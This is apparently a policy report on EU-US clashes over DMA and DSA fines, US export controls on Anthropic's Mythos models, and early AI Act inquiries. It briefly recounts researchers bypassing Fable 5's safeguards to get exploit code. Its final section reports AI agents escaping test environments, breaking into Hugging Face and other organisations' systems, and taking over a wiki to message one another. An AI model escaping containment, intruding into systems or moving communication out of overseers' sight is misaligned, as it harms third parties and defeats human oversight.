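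Google said publicly that the new search results were worse, according to Ars Technica's *Google complies with EU rules for travel searches* (2026). It also predicted that European hotels and airlines would lose traffic. The Next Web's *Google made search worse in Europe, and said so out loud* points out that those businesses can check the prediction themselves and have no reason to protect Google. The Commission had not yet said whether the new layout complied with the law.

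Two other DMA decisions from July 2026 require Google to open Android features to rival AI assistants and to share search data with competitors, including AI chatbots that offer search. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) says Google has asked the General Court to annul both decisions and to grant interim relief. It is unclear whether Google has also appealed against the fines.

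### Tariffs and restrictions on European firms

Trump had prepared for retaliation in a memorandum of 21 February 2025, *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion and Unfair Fines and Penalties*. It said that the administration would consider tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and fines on American companies. It told the US Trade Representative (USTR), who runs American trade policy, to consider reviving first-term investigations of digital taxes. Officials also had to examine whether European rules led American companies to restrict free speech. The memorandum only instructs officials, so the president still needs a statute to impose a tariff.

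In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under an emergency-powers law, which left him more dependent on Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. Section 301 lets the U.S. Trade Representative act against unreasonable or discriminatory foreign practices that burden American commerce. The Trade Representative can impose tariffs, or fees and restrictions on services.

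A Section 301 investigation takes time because the USTR must publish a notice and seek consultations with the foreign government, and it normally takes written comments and holds a hearing. In a case about German drug prices, USTR (2026) set a comment deadline of 10 August and a hearing for 22 September. Another case, about excess manufacturing capacity in 16 economies, opened in March 2026 and reached its findings on 25 November. The resulting tariffs are still proposals, and hearings on them begin on 25 January 2027, according to Wiley Rein's *USTR Announces Affirmative Section 301 Determinations And Proposes New Tariffs* (2026). At that speed, an investigation of the Google fine opened in July 2026 would not have produced a tariff before 2027.

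Mason mentions, as a possible shortcut, that Trump could reuse a dormant Section 301 investigation of European digital services taxes. But a fine for breaking competition rules is not a tax, and an importer who had to pay the tariff would surely make that argument in court. Two small businesses have already sued over the use of Section 301 to replace the tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down.

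Trump threatened the EU with a Section 301 case in September 2025, after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising technology (Fortnam, 2025, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*). In December 2025 the administration was preparing an investigation, according to an unnamed person cited in Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. In July 2026 Trump promised to open one "immediately", but by early December the USTR did not appear to have published the notice that would formally open it.

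The EU faces new American tariffs, but on grounds other than the fines. In July 2026 the administration announced duties of at least 10% on about 60 trading partners, citing forced labour. The November proposal on excess capacity would set a rate of 15% for the EU, or 20% if consultations or existing commitments prove unsatisfactory, according to the National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). The USTR opened the excess capacity investigation four months before the Google fine, so the tariff is not a punishment for the fine. Washington could still use the gap between 15% and 20% to bargain over digital rules, although the tariff would legally have to concern excess capacity.

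The Commission insists that all these tariffs together must not exceed the 15% ceiling the two sides agreed in 2025. If the United States breaks the agreement, the EU can suspend its own tariff cuts on American goods, according to HuffPost Greece's *Κομισιόν προς ΗΠΑ*.

Washington could aim restrictions on services more precisely than tariffs. On 16 December 2025, eleven days after the X fine, the USTR named European companies that had benefited from open access to the American market, including the software company SAP, the delivery company DHL and the French laboratory Mistral AI. It warned that American law permitted "fees or restrictions on foreign services". A fee on SAP would give a large German company a strong reason to complain to the German government about the Commission's enforcement. Washington does not seem to have imposed any such measure.

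In August 2025 Trump also threatened to limit exports of American chips to countries that regulate or tax American technology companies. For the AI Act, this may be a more serious threat than a tariff on cars, since Europe buys most of its advanced AI chips from American companies. Washington has since issued an export order covering Anthropic's models, though not as retaliation for a fine.

### Pressure on the companies themselves

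American authorities can also pressure the companies that must comply with EU law. In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote to 13 technology companies, including Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and X. The FTC enforces American consumer-protection and competition law. Ferguson warned that a company might break that law if it censored Americans or weakened their data security to satisfy a foreign government, and he named the DSA as a concern.

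His legal basis was Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. If a messaging company promises encrypted chats and then quietly weakens the encryption at a foreign government's request, it has arguably deceived its users. The letter creates no new duty, and the FTC does not seem to have sued any company on this theory.

Ferguson also warned companies not to apply foreign rules to Americans just because a single worldwide policy is simpler. Google avoided that problem by changing its search results only in Europe. A laboratory would find this harder, because it usually serves the same model everywhere. If it retrained the model to satisfy the AI Office, Americans would probably get the new version too.

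I doubt that the FTC could win a case over a change that made a model less willing to help with a cyberattack. The FTC would have a better argument if the AI Office had asked for changes to how the model discusses politics. The letter does not cover giving documents to a foreign regulator, so a laboratory could hardly use it to refuse a request for information under the AI Act.

In February 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, issued binding subpoenas to eight technology companies for their communications with foreign governments about content rules. In a July 2025 report, the committee alleged that the DSA forces platforms to censor speech worldwide. In early 2026 it released the Commission's confidential decision against X.

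The committee could demand a laboratory's correspondence with the AI Office in the same way. The AI Act requires the Commission to protect a company's trade secrets, but the Act does not bind Congress. If laboratories and AI Office officials expect their letters to appear in a congressional report, they have good reason to put less in writing.

| Instrument | Threat | Action by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
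| Presidential memorandum | Tariffs in response to fines and digital taxes | Instructions to officials since February 2025 |
| Section 301 tariffs over digital fines | September 2025, July 2026 | No formal investigation reported |
| Fees or restrictions on European services | December 2025 | None reported |
| Visa bans | Policy announced in May 2025 | Bans on five people in December 2025 |
| Congressional subpoenas | Contempt proceedings for companies that refuse | Subpoenas to eight companies; publication of the X decision |
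| FTC enforcement | Letter to 13 companies in August 2025 | No case reported |

The American government has acted against five individuals and demanded files from technology companies, most of them American. As far as is known, it has not imposed a tariff on European goods because of a digital fine.

### The American argument and the Commission's reply

The American complaint about discrimination is strongest against the DMA. The law applies only to companies above certain thresholds for size and number of users. By mid-2024 the Commission had named seven gatekeepers, five of them American. Every company it has fined under the DMA so far (Apple, Meta and Google) is American. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that receives funding from large technology companies, makes the complaint at length. Its introduction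 argues that a country has a right to respond when an ally's rules disproportionately burden its leading firms. On this view, it does not matter that the law never mentions nationality, because lawmakers knew which companies the thresholds would catch.

The Commission replies that the thresholds are the same for everyone and that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and Booking, a Dutch company, also met them. Geraldine Byrne Nason, Ireland's ambassador in Washington, said of the Google fine: "We do not discriminate."

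Because American companies dominate search, app stores and social media, even a neutral law about dominant platforms would mostly affect them. The list of fined companies therefore cannot show whether the EU is singling them out. A better test is how the EU treats a non-American company for similar conduct. On the day it fined X, the Commission accepted TikTok's commitments to fix its own advertising archive and imposed no fine. Critics can point to this as favouritism towards a Chinese company. The Commission says that TikTok, unlike X, offered to fix the problem.

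Washington also objects to how far the rules reach into American businesses. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said that recent DMA measures amounted to "de facto forced technology transfer and intellectual property theft", according to Qazinform's *Trump threatens EU with trade probe over fines against US tech giants*. He has a point that an order to share search data or open an operating system takes away something Google built, largely in the United States. The Commission holds that Google may keep its advantage elsewhere but must let rivals compete for European customers. American courts order similar remedies in antitrust cases. In 2025 a federal judge in Washington ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors.

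The free-speech argument extends beyond the X fine. A platform facing a fine of 6% of its turnover will probably delete too much, and if it applies one set of rules worldwide, Americans lose posts that American law protects. The House committee's report described a 2025 Commission workshop exercise that treated the phrase "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech. Critics don't see a transparency duty as neutral either, because researchers who gain access to X's data may use it to campaign for more removals.

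The Commission answers that the DSA applies to services in the EU and leaves it to other EU and national laws to define illegal speech. The X decision supports the Commission, because X could have complied without deleting any posts. The American worry about over-deletion is reasonable, but it applies much more to the part of the X investigation about illegal content, which the December decision left open, than to a dispute about checkmarks and advertising records.

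An AI Act case could revive the argument that EU fines are censorship. The Code of Practice lists "harmful manipulation" among the systemic risks that a laboratory must assess. A fine over a model's power to persuade voters would be much easier to describe as censorship than a fine for failing to protect a model's weights from theft.

### Has the pressure deterred the Commission?

*EU stands up to Big Tech with €120 million fine to X* (2025), by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, treats the fine as evidence that the EU can enforce its law despite political pressure. The fine shows that threats do not always prevent a penalty, but they may still delay one or make it smaller.

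No fine under either law predates Trump's return to office in January 2025, so a true comparison of before and after is impossible. The best substitute is to compare the earliest fines with the later ones:

| Case | Investigation opened | Preliminary findings | Decision | Time taken | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple (DMA) | March 2024 | June 2024 | April 2025 | 13 months | €500m |
| Meta (DMA) | March 2024 | July 2024 | April 2025 | 13 months | €200m |
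| X (DSA) | December 2023 | July 2024 | December 2025 | 24 months | €120m |
| Google (DMA) | March 2024 | March 2025 | July 2026 | 28 months | €890m |

The Commission opened the Apple, Meta and Google investigations on the same day, but the Google case took more than twice as long as the others. The Google investigation was already behind the other two by the end of 2024, so Trump doesn't explain all of the difference. But Google also waited longer for a decision after the preliminary findings, at 16 months compared with about ten for Apple and Meta.

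During that period the EU was trying to save its trade deal with the United States. Mint's *Google hit with $1 billion EU fine over search, play store breaches* notes that the EU finally ratified the deal in June 2026, a month before the fine. The Commission may have waited to fine Google until the deal was safe. It may also have needed time to negotiate with Google, which had been proposing and testing changes to its search results.

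The evidence of a delay is clearer in another Google case. In September 2025 the Commission held back its advertising-technology fine after the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected, according to news reports at the time. The EU was waiting for Washington to lower its tariffs on European cars. The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion after a delay of less than a week.

The most direct evidence comes from inside the EU institutions. In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that tariff threats had influenced how the Commission handled cases against American companies for 18 months and had divided officials over how firmly to apply the rules. Mediafax's *UE vrea să restricționeze accesul copiilor la rețelele sociale* relays the report, including an unnamed official's remark that the EU avoids unnecessary provocations over technology. Anthony Whelan, the Commission's most senior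 competition official, denied that geopolitical pressure was stopping it from opening investigations of American companies. Both accounts can be true, since a regulator can open every case it wants and still wait for a politically calm moment to conclude one.

The size of the fines is weaker evidence that the Commission backed down. Mint points out that the €890 million total is among the EU's smallest penalties against Google, and it is also a small fraction of the legal maximum. But the larger penalties were for breaches of competition law, some of which had lasted for years, while the DMA's obligations had applied for only a few weeks when the Commission opened its case.

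The earlier DMA fines are a fairer comparison. Apple and Meta were each fined between 0.13% and 0.14% of their worldwide turnover in the previous year. Google's two fines were each between 0.12% and 0.13% of Alphabet's turnover, which was about $403 billion in 2025. Fifteen months of further threats therefore made almost no difference to the rate. The February 2025 memorandum came before all four fines, so the Commission may have set a low rate from the beginning because it feared retaliation. It may equally have wanted to start gently under a new law.

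The X fine is harder to judge. Outside estimates put X's own revenue at less than $3 billion a year, so the maximum fine of 6% would be under $180 million, and the €120 million penalty was most of that. It does look like a retreat from the penalty of more than $1 billion that the EU was considering, according to an April 2025 *New York Times* report, but that figure seems to have assumed that the Commission would count the revenue of Musk's other companies.

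The Commission's conduct after a fine may matter as much as the amount. Foo reported in *Google hit with $1 billion EU fine* that Google would probably avoid further penalties because regulators were pleased with its progress. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, called the decision "decisive yet balanced". According to ITIF, Greer had said in April that the two sides were discussing the DMA "really for the first time ever". After the fine, he said that real dialogue needed "a ceasefire". The Commission would accept Google's changes quickly if it wanted to avoid a tariff, but also if it thought the changes were good enough.

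These cases cannot show how often pressure works, because both ended in fines. If the Commission had dropped a case against another American company for fear of tariffs, there might be no public record of the investigation. Both companies are also unusual. X's owner attacked the EU publicly throughout the case, which would have made backing down embarrassing, and Google had already received several EU fines and knew how to negotiate with the Commission.

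All four investigations in the table also began before Trump returned to office, so dropping them afterwards would have been an obvious concession. The Commission has opened new ones since, including a DSA investigation in January 2026, a month after the visa bans, over sexualised images that X's Grok chatbot had produced. That supports Whelan's denial, but opening an investigation is politically much easier than imposing a fine. The same will be true of the AI Act proceedings the Commission is planning. Virkkunen, who signed the Google search decision, is also the commissioner responsible for the AI Office.

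## Anthropic's Mythos: when US export controls decide who may test a model

Washington retaliated over the X and Google fines after the EU had acted. The US government can also step in before the EU has a case, by forbidding a provider to let Europeans use or test its model. It did this to Anthropic for 18 days in June 2026, while EU officials were negotiating for access to Mythos, the company's most capable model.

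### The offer to ENISA

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find security flaws in software better than most people. It considered the model too risky for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the preview to 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and to about 40 other organisations so that they could fix important software before similar tools became widely available.

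Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also got access and published its assessment within about a week. EU authorities had to rely on what Anthropic told them. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Politico asked officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's agency confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, and it had not tested the model. The AI Office was in contact with the company under the Code of Practice, but the Commission did not answer when asked whether the Office had access to Mythos.

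The Commission could not compel Anthropic to give it access to the model, because its enforcement powers began only in August. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament asked Virkkunen to obtain access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing because of the short notice. OpenAI offered the Commission access to its own new model in a letter from George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led its talks with governments, IAPP reported.

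Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco on 29 May. Over the weekend the company told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). ENISA still had to show that it could keep the model secure, a condition Pisonero Hernández described in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. The two sides also had to settle how much of the EU's systems Anthropic could see when European bodies used Mythos, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. The EU's worry was reasonable, because an agency that asks a hosted model to look for flaws in its software has to send that software to someone else's servers.

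### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, before ENISA had received anything, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that both versions use the same underlying model.

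Researchers at Amazon found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon and US officials discussed the finding, and on the evening of Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, ordering it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, anywhere in the world. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. According to the copy described in News Times (2026), Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if Anthropic disobeyed.

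Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that other models on the market could find the same flaws. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, replied that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*. He said the administration wanted Fable back on sale as soon as Anthropic fixed the problem.

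Anthropic and the Trump administration already distrusted each other. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, recounts how Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. An American laboratory that hopes the US government will protect it from EU enforcement therefore also has to consider that the same government might act against it.

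The order did not mention the older Mythos Preview. About 200 organisations had access to it by June, and some kept it, including the security company Dragos, according to Constantin (2026), *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. The same article says that ENISA was cut off, but an ENISA official had confirmed after Anthropic's offer that the agency had no working access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The order therefore delayed the negotiations rather than interrupting a test.

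### How the EU got Mythos 5

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, dropping the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. The list covered American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed under the original order.

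Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, and had promised the government expanded early access to future models. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said two weeks of joint work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July.

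Foreign partners did not regain access to Mythos 5 at the same time. Anthropic restored it to the approved American organisations and said it was still coordinating with the government about the others. A licence was no longer required, so the company was apparently waiting for informal approval.

The Commission announced on 10 September that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. That was more than three months after the offer, and ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, a newer version that already existed. The British institute did not get Mythos 5.1 either, according to an unnamed person cited in Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

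| Version | Released | Who could use it | EU access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | About 50 organisations at first, later about 200; the British institute | Presumably the version offered to ENISA in May; no test reported |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | The public, except from 12 June to 1 July | The same as any customer |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | Selected partners; from 26 June, approved US organisations | ENISA, confirmed on 10 September |
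| Mythos 5.1 | By September | Not on general sale | None |

ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defensive work, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The price is not public, and it is not known whether ENISA may share its results with the AI Office, which would need them to judge whether Anthropic is meeting its duties.

Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* calls the test one of the first practical uses of Article 55 of the AI Act, but that article sets out the provider's duties. The power to test a model is in Article 92. The Commission did not claim to have used either article. It credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic and would not say whether political pressure had helped.

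The US order caused only part of the delay. The talks were already slow before it, and they continued for more than two months after it ended. OpenAI was much quicker. ENISA had GPT-6 Astra about a week after its launch on 3 September and had already received an earlier OpenAI cybersecurity model, according to Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*.

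### Is using a hosted model an export?

American companies usually check a published list of controlled products and destinations to find out whether they need an export licence. Lutnick used a faster tool, an "is-informed" letter. With it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, can tell a single company in confidence that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. BIS doesn't have to consult the public first. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the Anthropic letter and that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026).

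The letter relied on two legal provisions. One bars exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the first an odd basis for an order against all foreigners. A rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence does not obviously justify cutting off a cybersecurity official at ENISA's headquarters in Athens.

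Lawyers disagree most about what crossed a border. When someone in Athens sends Fable 5 a question, only the question and the answer travel, while the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay on a server. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. It adds that a bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS does not have it yet. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, since Congress sometimes spells out a power an agency already has.

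The rules also cover "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country. Lutnick's letter applied this rule to people who only used the models. According to Harvard Law Review, using a model probably doesn't count as a release, because the user never sees the weights or the code.

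Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By analogy, the possibility of distillation should not make every answer an export.

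The government's best argument may be that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology. Alan Rozenshtein, an American law professor, has suggested that an answer could qualify if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. Working code for a cyberattack might meet that test, but a cooking recipe would not. The June letter did not rely on this theory. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein calls the government's authority "plausible" overall.

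No court has decided the matter. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned. The 2018 Act also exempts export-control decisions from the ordinary rules on judicial review, which leaves a challenger with narrower arguments. The next company to get a letter will probably comply first, as Anthropic did.

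How often the government sends such letters will depend on what it is trying to control. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two approaches. The government could restrict only models that give adversaries something they cannot get elsewhere, which would make controls rare. Or it could restrict any model with a sensitive capability, which would cover nearly every frontier model. Anthropic's defence assumed the first approach. Hoefer takes the second seriously too, because a government cannot take back a capability once it has spread. Commerce has not published a standard, so European regulators cannot predict which models it might bar them from accessing.

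### When Brussels demands access and Washington forbids it

Virkkunen told the European Parliament that access to models would become "mandatory" where necessary from August, Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. No demand for such access is public so far.

US and EU law would not usually conflict here. Under BIS's older reading of the rules, the AI Office can query a hosted model without an American licence. A conflict arises if Commerce sends another letter like the one it sent in June.

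If the letter forced the provider to withdraw the model everywhere, the Commission could wait, because Europeans could no longer use it. Enforcement would be harder if the letter allowed a safeguarded version to be sold in Europe but reserved the less restricted one for approved Americans. Anthropic's models were available on roughly those terms in July and August. The AI Act attaches its duties to the model, so the Commission could argue that it was entitled to test the model underlying Fable 5 without Fable's safeguards because Fable 5 was on the EU market. That would largely mean testing Mythos 5. Anthropic might answer that it sold Mythos 5 separately and to different customers, but this would be hard to sustain because Anthropic itself has said that the two share one model.

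A provider caught between the two governments would probably plead impossibility. EU law recognises *force majeure*, which excuses a failure caused by abnormal and unforeseeable events that the party could not have avoided with due care. After the June 2026 order, a provider would struggle to call an American export order unforeseeable. The June order also required a licence instead of imposing an absolute ban, so the provider would at least have to show that it had applied for the licence and pressed for an answer.

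A company could draw a second defence from competition law. In *Ladbroke Racing* (1997), which concerned a member state's law, the Court of Justice held that companies are not liable for conduct that national law requires, but remain liable if the authorities merely encouraged it. In *Wood Pulp* (1988), American exporters argued that the EU's rules clashed with a US statute on export cartels. The Court found no clash because the statute allowed such cartels without requiring them, so it did not have to decide what happens when a foreign law forbids what EU law demands.

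If the Court applied the same reasoning to the AI Act, a binding export order might excuse a provider, but an informal request from the US government would not. Anthropic would have struggled to use this defence if the Commission had demanded access to Mythos 5 in August 2026, because the controls had ended on 30 June and its continued "coordinating" with the government would have been hard to present as a legal obligation.

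The provider could also argue that it lacked the intent or negligence that a fine requires, but this is more likely to reduce the fine than to eliminate it. A company that refuses access on its lawyers' advice is acting intentionally, even if reluctantly. US courts faced the reverse situation in *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), where Swiss secrecy law prevented a Swiss company from producing documents that a US court had ordered. The Supreme Court held that the lower court should not have dismissed the company's case, because the company had tried in good faith to comply. The Commission doesn't have to follow this precedent, but it would look unreasonable if it gave no credit for a serious attempt to get a licence.

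The provider would almost certainly obey the US government, whatever the Commission decided. AI Act fines fall only on the company, but a wilful breach of American export law carries up to 20 years in prison, and the managers who would risk it live in the United States.

The EU also has a "blocking statute" from 1996, which forbids European companies from complying with certain American sanctions, mainly against Cuba and Iran. The Commission could try to extend it to export orders on AI models. That would put the laboratories' Irish subsidiaries at legal risk without making any model available for testing, because the American parent companies control the servers.

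### Testing in America, licences and agreements

Sending European testers to San Francisco would not avoid an order like June's, which covered foreigners in the United States as well as abroad. The Commission could instead appoint American experts, since Article 92 allows outside evaluators. They could use the model without a deemed export, but they might need a licence to send Brussels the details. A conclusion such as "the safeguards failed in 40 of 100 attempts" should cause little difficulty. But the attack code the model wrote in those attempts might be controlled technology under Rozenshtein's theory, and the AI Office would want to see some of it before imposing a fine.

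The legal risk also grows with the tester's level of access. The BIS opinions favor testers who only ask the model questions, but examining source code or handling the weights is much closer to an ordinary transfer of technology. Because the AI Act lets the Commission request source code, the Commission's most thorough evaluations would be the easiest for the US government to stop.

A licence for regulators would be the simplest solution. Commerce could model it on the letter of 26 June, putting the AI Office and ENISA, together with their staff, on a list of approved organisations. Lutnick justified the June exemptions by saying that the department had assessed the risk of the model reaching the wrong hands and found adequate safeguards. The Commission and ENISA are preparing for that kind of assessment by building a secure testing platform with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's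 science service. The platform is due by the end of 2026.

But Commerce could remove the AI Office from such a list as easily as add it, perhaps during a dispute over a fine. A provider that did not want the AI Office to examine its model might also welcome a long wait for the licence.

An agreement between the United States and the EU could make the permission more durable. The United States would promise licences for named European testers within a fixed time, and the EU would promise to protect the model and limit who sees the results. Britain's experience suggests that good relations without such a promise are not enough, since its institute tested the first Mythos within days but reportedly did not receive version 5.1. There is some political interest. EU ministers called in early December for an international agreement on AI safety, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*,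 and Hungary proposed placing independent evaluators inside frontier laboratories by law. European evaluators there would still need American permission under an order like the one in June.

The Commission's first public complaint about the order was that US controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). On its face, the order treated allies and adversaries alike, and the exemptions that followed went to American organisations. Washington makes much the same complaint about the EU's Digital Markets Act. The Commission would have trouble pressing its case, because world trade rules include a national security exception and the United States maintains that no trade panel may question how it uses that exception.

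Little suggests that the order was aimed at Europe. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read it as a deliberate "kill switch" against allies, and the fact that it also shut out foreign employees in California supports him. But the motive matters less to the AI Office than the result, because an order about a jailbreak can block an evaluation as completely as one designed to protect a company from a fine.

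### Models that companies keep out of Europe

Sometimes the company itself withholds a model from Europeans. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which process images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed the "unpredictable nature" of European regulation. The licence for Llama 3.2, published that September, excluded people living in the EU and companies based there from using the image models. Meta repeated the exclusion for Llama 4 in April 2025, while its text-only models remained available.

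The AI Act was probably not the main reason. The July announcement came a month after Meta had paused training on Europeans' public posts because of its dispute with the Irish privacy regulator. The decision also cost Meta few direct sales, because the company gave the weights away. The case shows that a large company will withhold a particular model from Europe, but it is much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI or Anthropic would give up paying customers there.

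Meta's exclusion also had a gap, because the licence let Europeans use products that other companies built on the image models. For a newer model with the same licence, Meta could claim the exception in the Commission's guidelines for developers that clearly exclude the EU. The Commission might answer that a licence permitting Europeans to use such products does not clearly exclude the EU.

The June order is better evidence of how withdrawal harms a company that sells its models. Anthropic apologised to its customers on the first day, added a classifier that it admits blocks more harmless requests, and made several promises to the US government to get its models back on sale. Some customers may also have started looking for other suppliers. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that strict American controls encourage foreign buyers to switch suppliers and foreign countries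 to develop their own. A laboratory that left the EU voluntarily to avoid a fine would face the same problem and could not blame a government for it. Its threat to leave should worry the Commission less than a threat to delay one new model, because a delay harms the company far less and Meta has already carried out such a threat.

The Commission can threaten to order a provider to withdraw a model from the EU, but that threat is harder to use with Mythos. European politicians spent the spring of 2026 asking for more access to the model, and ENISA now uses it to look for weaknesses before attackers do. If the Commission banned such a model, European defenders would lose it, while attackers outside the EU could keep using whatever they had. The threat is more credible against a chatbot with many competitors. A ban would have no effect if the US government had already shut off the model.

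## The first AI Act inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first case for the Commission's new powers over models arose just before those powers began. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had left one of its test environments and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that acts over many steps without a person directing each one.) On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Neither company had planned the attacks.

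More cases came out in September. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring and used it to post about 18,000 messages to one another. In May its models had also escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site where programmers share code. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test.

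### From private briefings to formal requests

Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The European Parliament seems to have had no such warning. Brando Benifei, its lead negotiator on the AI Act, complained of the Hugging Face attack that "we learned of it from a corporate blog," according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

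The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already received them. Mondaq's date must therefore be too late for at least some of them.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests. In the first, the Commission asked developers of the most advanced models how they secure their models, allow outside testing and monitor use after release. In the second, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Only the first has much to do with the incidents, and the Commission did not name the developers that received it. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen said that some developers had received no request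 because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. OpenAI and Anthropic could have been among these, since both were talking to the Commission by then.

In an interview on 9 October, reported in dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), Virkkunen confirmed that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, and from several Chinese companies. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which recounts the Euronews report, the two laboratories had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient.

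Also on 9 October, the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, held a special meeting about models escaping control. The European Commission lists two other topics: whether people can still monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. No formal alert from the panel about these incidents is public.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* adds that each company had received two requests and that the replies arrived on 24 November. The Commission does not appear to have announced formal proceedings so far.

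| Step | What the Commission has confirmed | What rests on press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Briefings before disclosure | Both companies gave them | |
| August requests | Sent to more than 30 companies | The exact day |
| Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic | Sent by 9 October | Sent in October, after voluntary answers fell short; two for each company |
| Replies | Received and under assessment | Received on 24 November |
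| Formal proceedings | None announced | Planned for December or January |

The German technology site Hardwareluxx notes in *Hugging-Face-Hack* that nobody has said whether the Commission sent simple requests or formal decisions. The distinction matters less for AI models than for AI systems, because a company may ignore a simple request about a system, but the Commission can fine it for ignoring either kind about a model.

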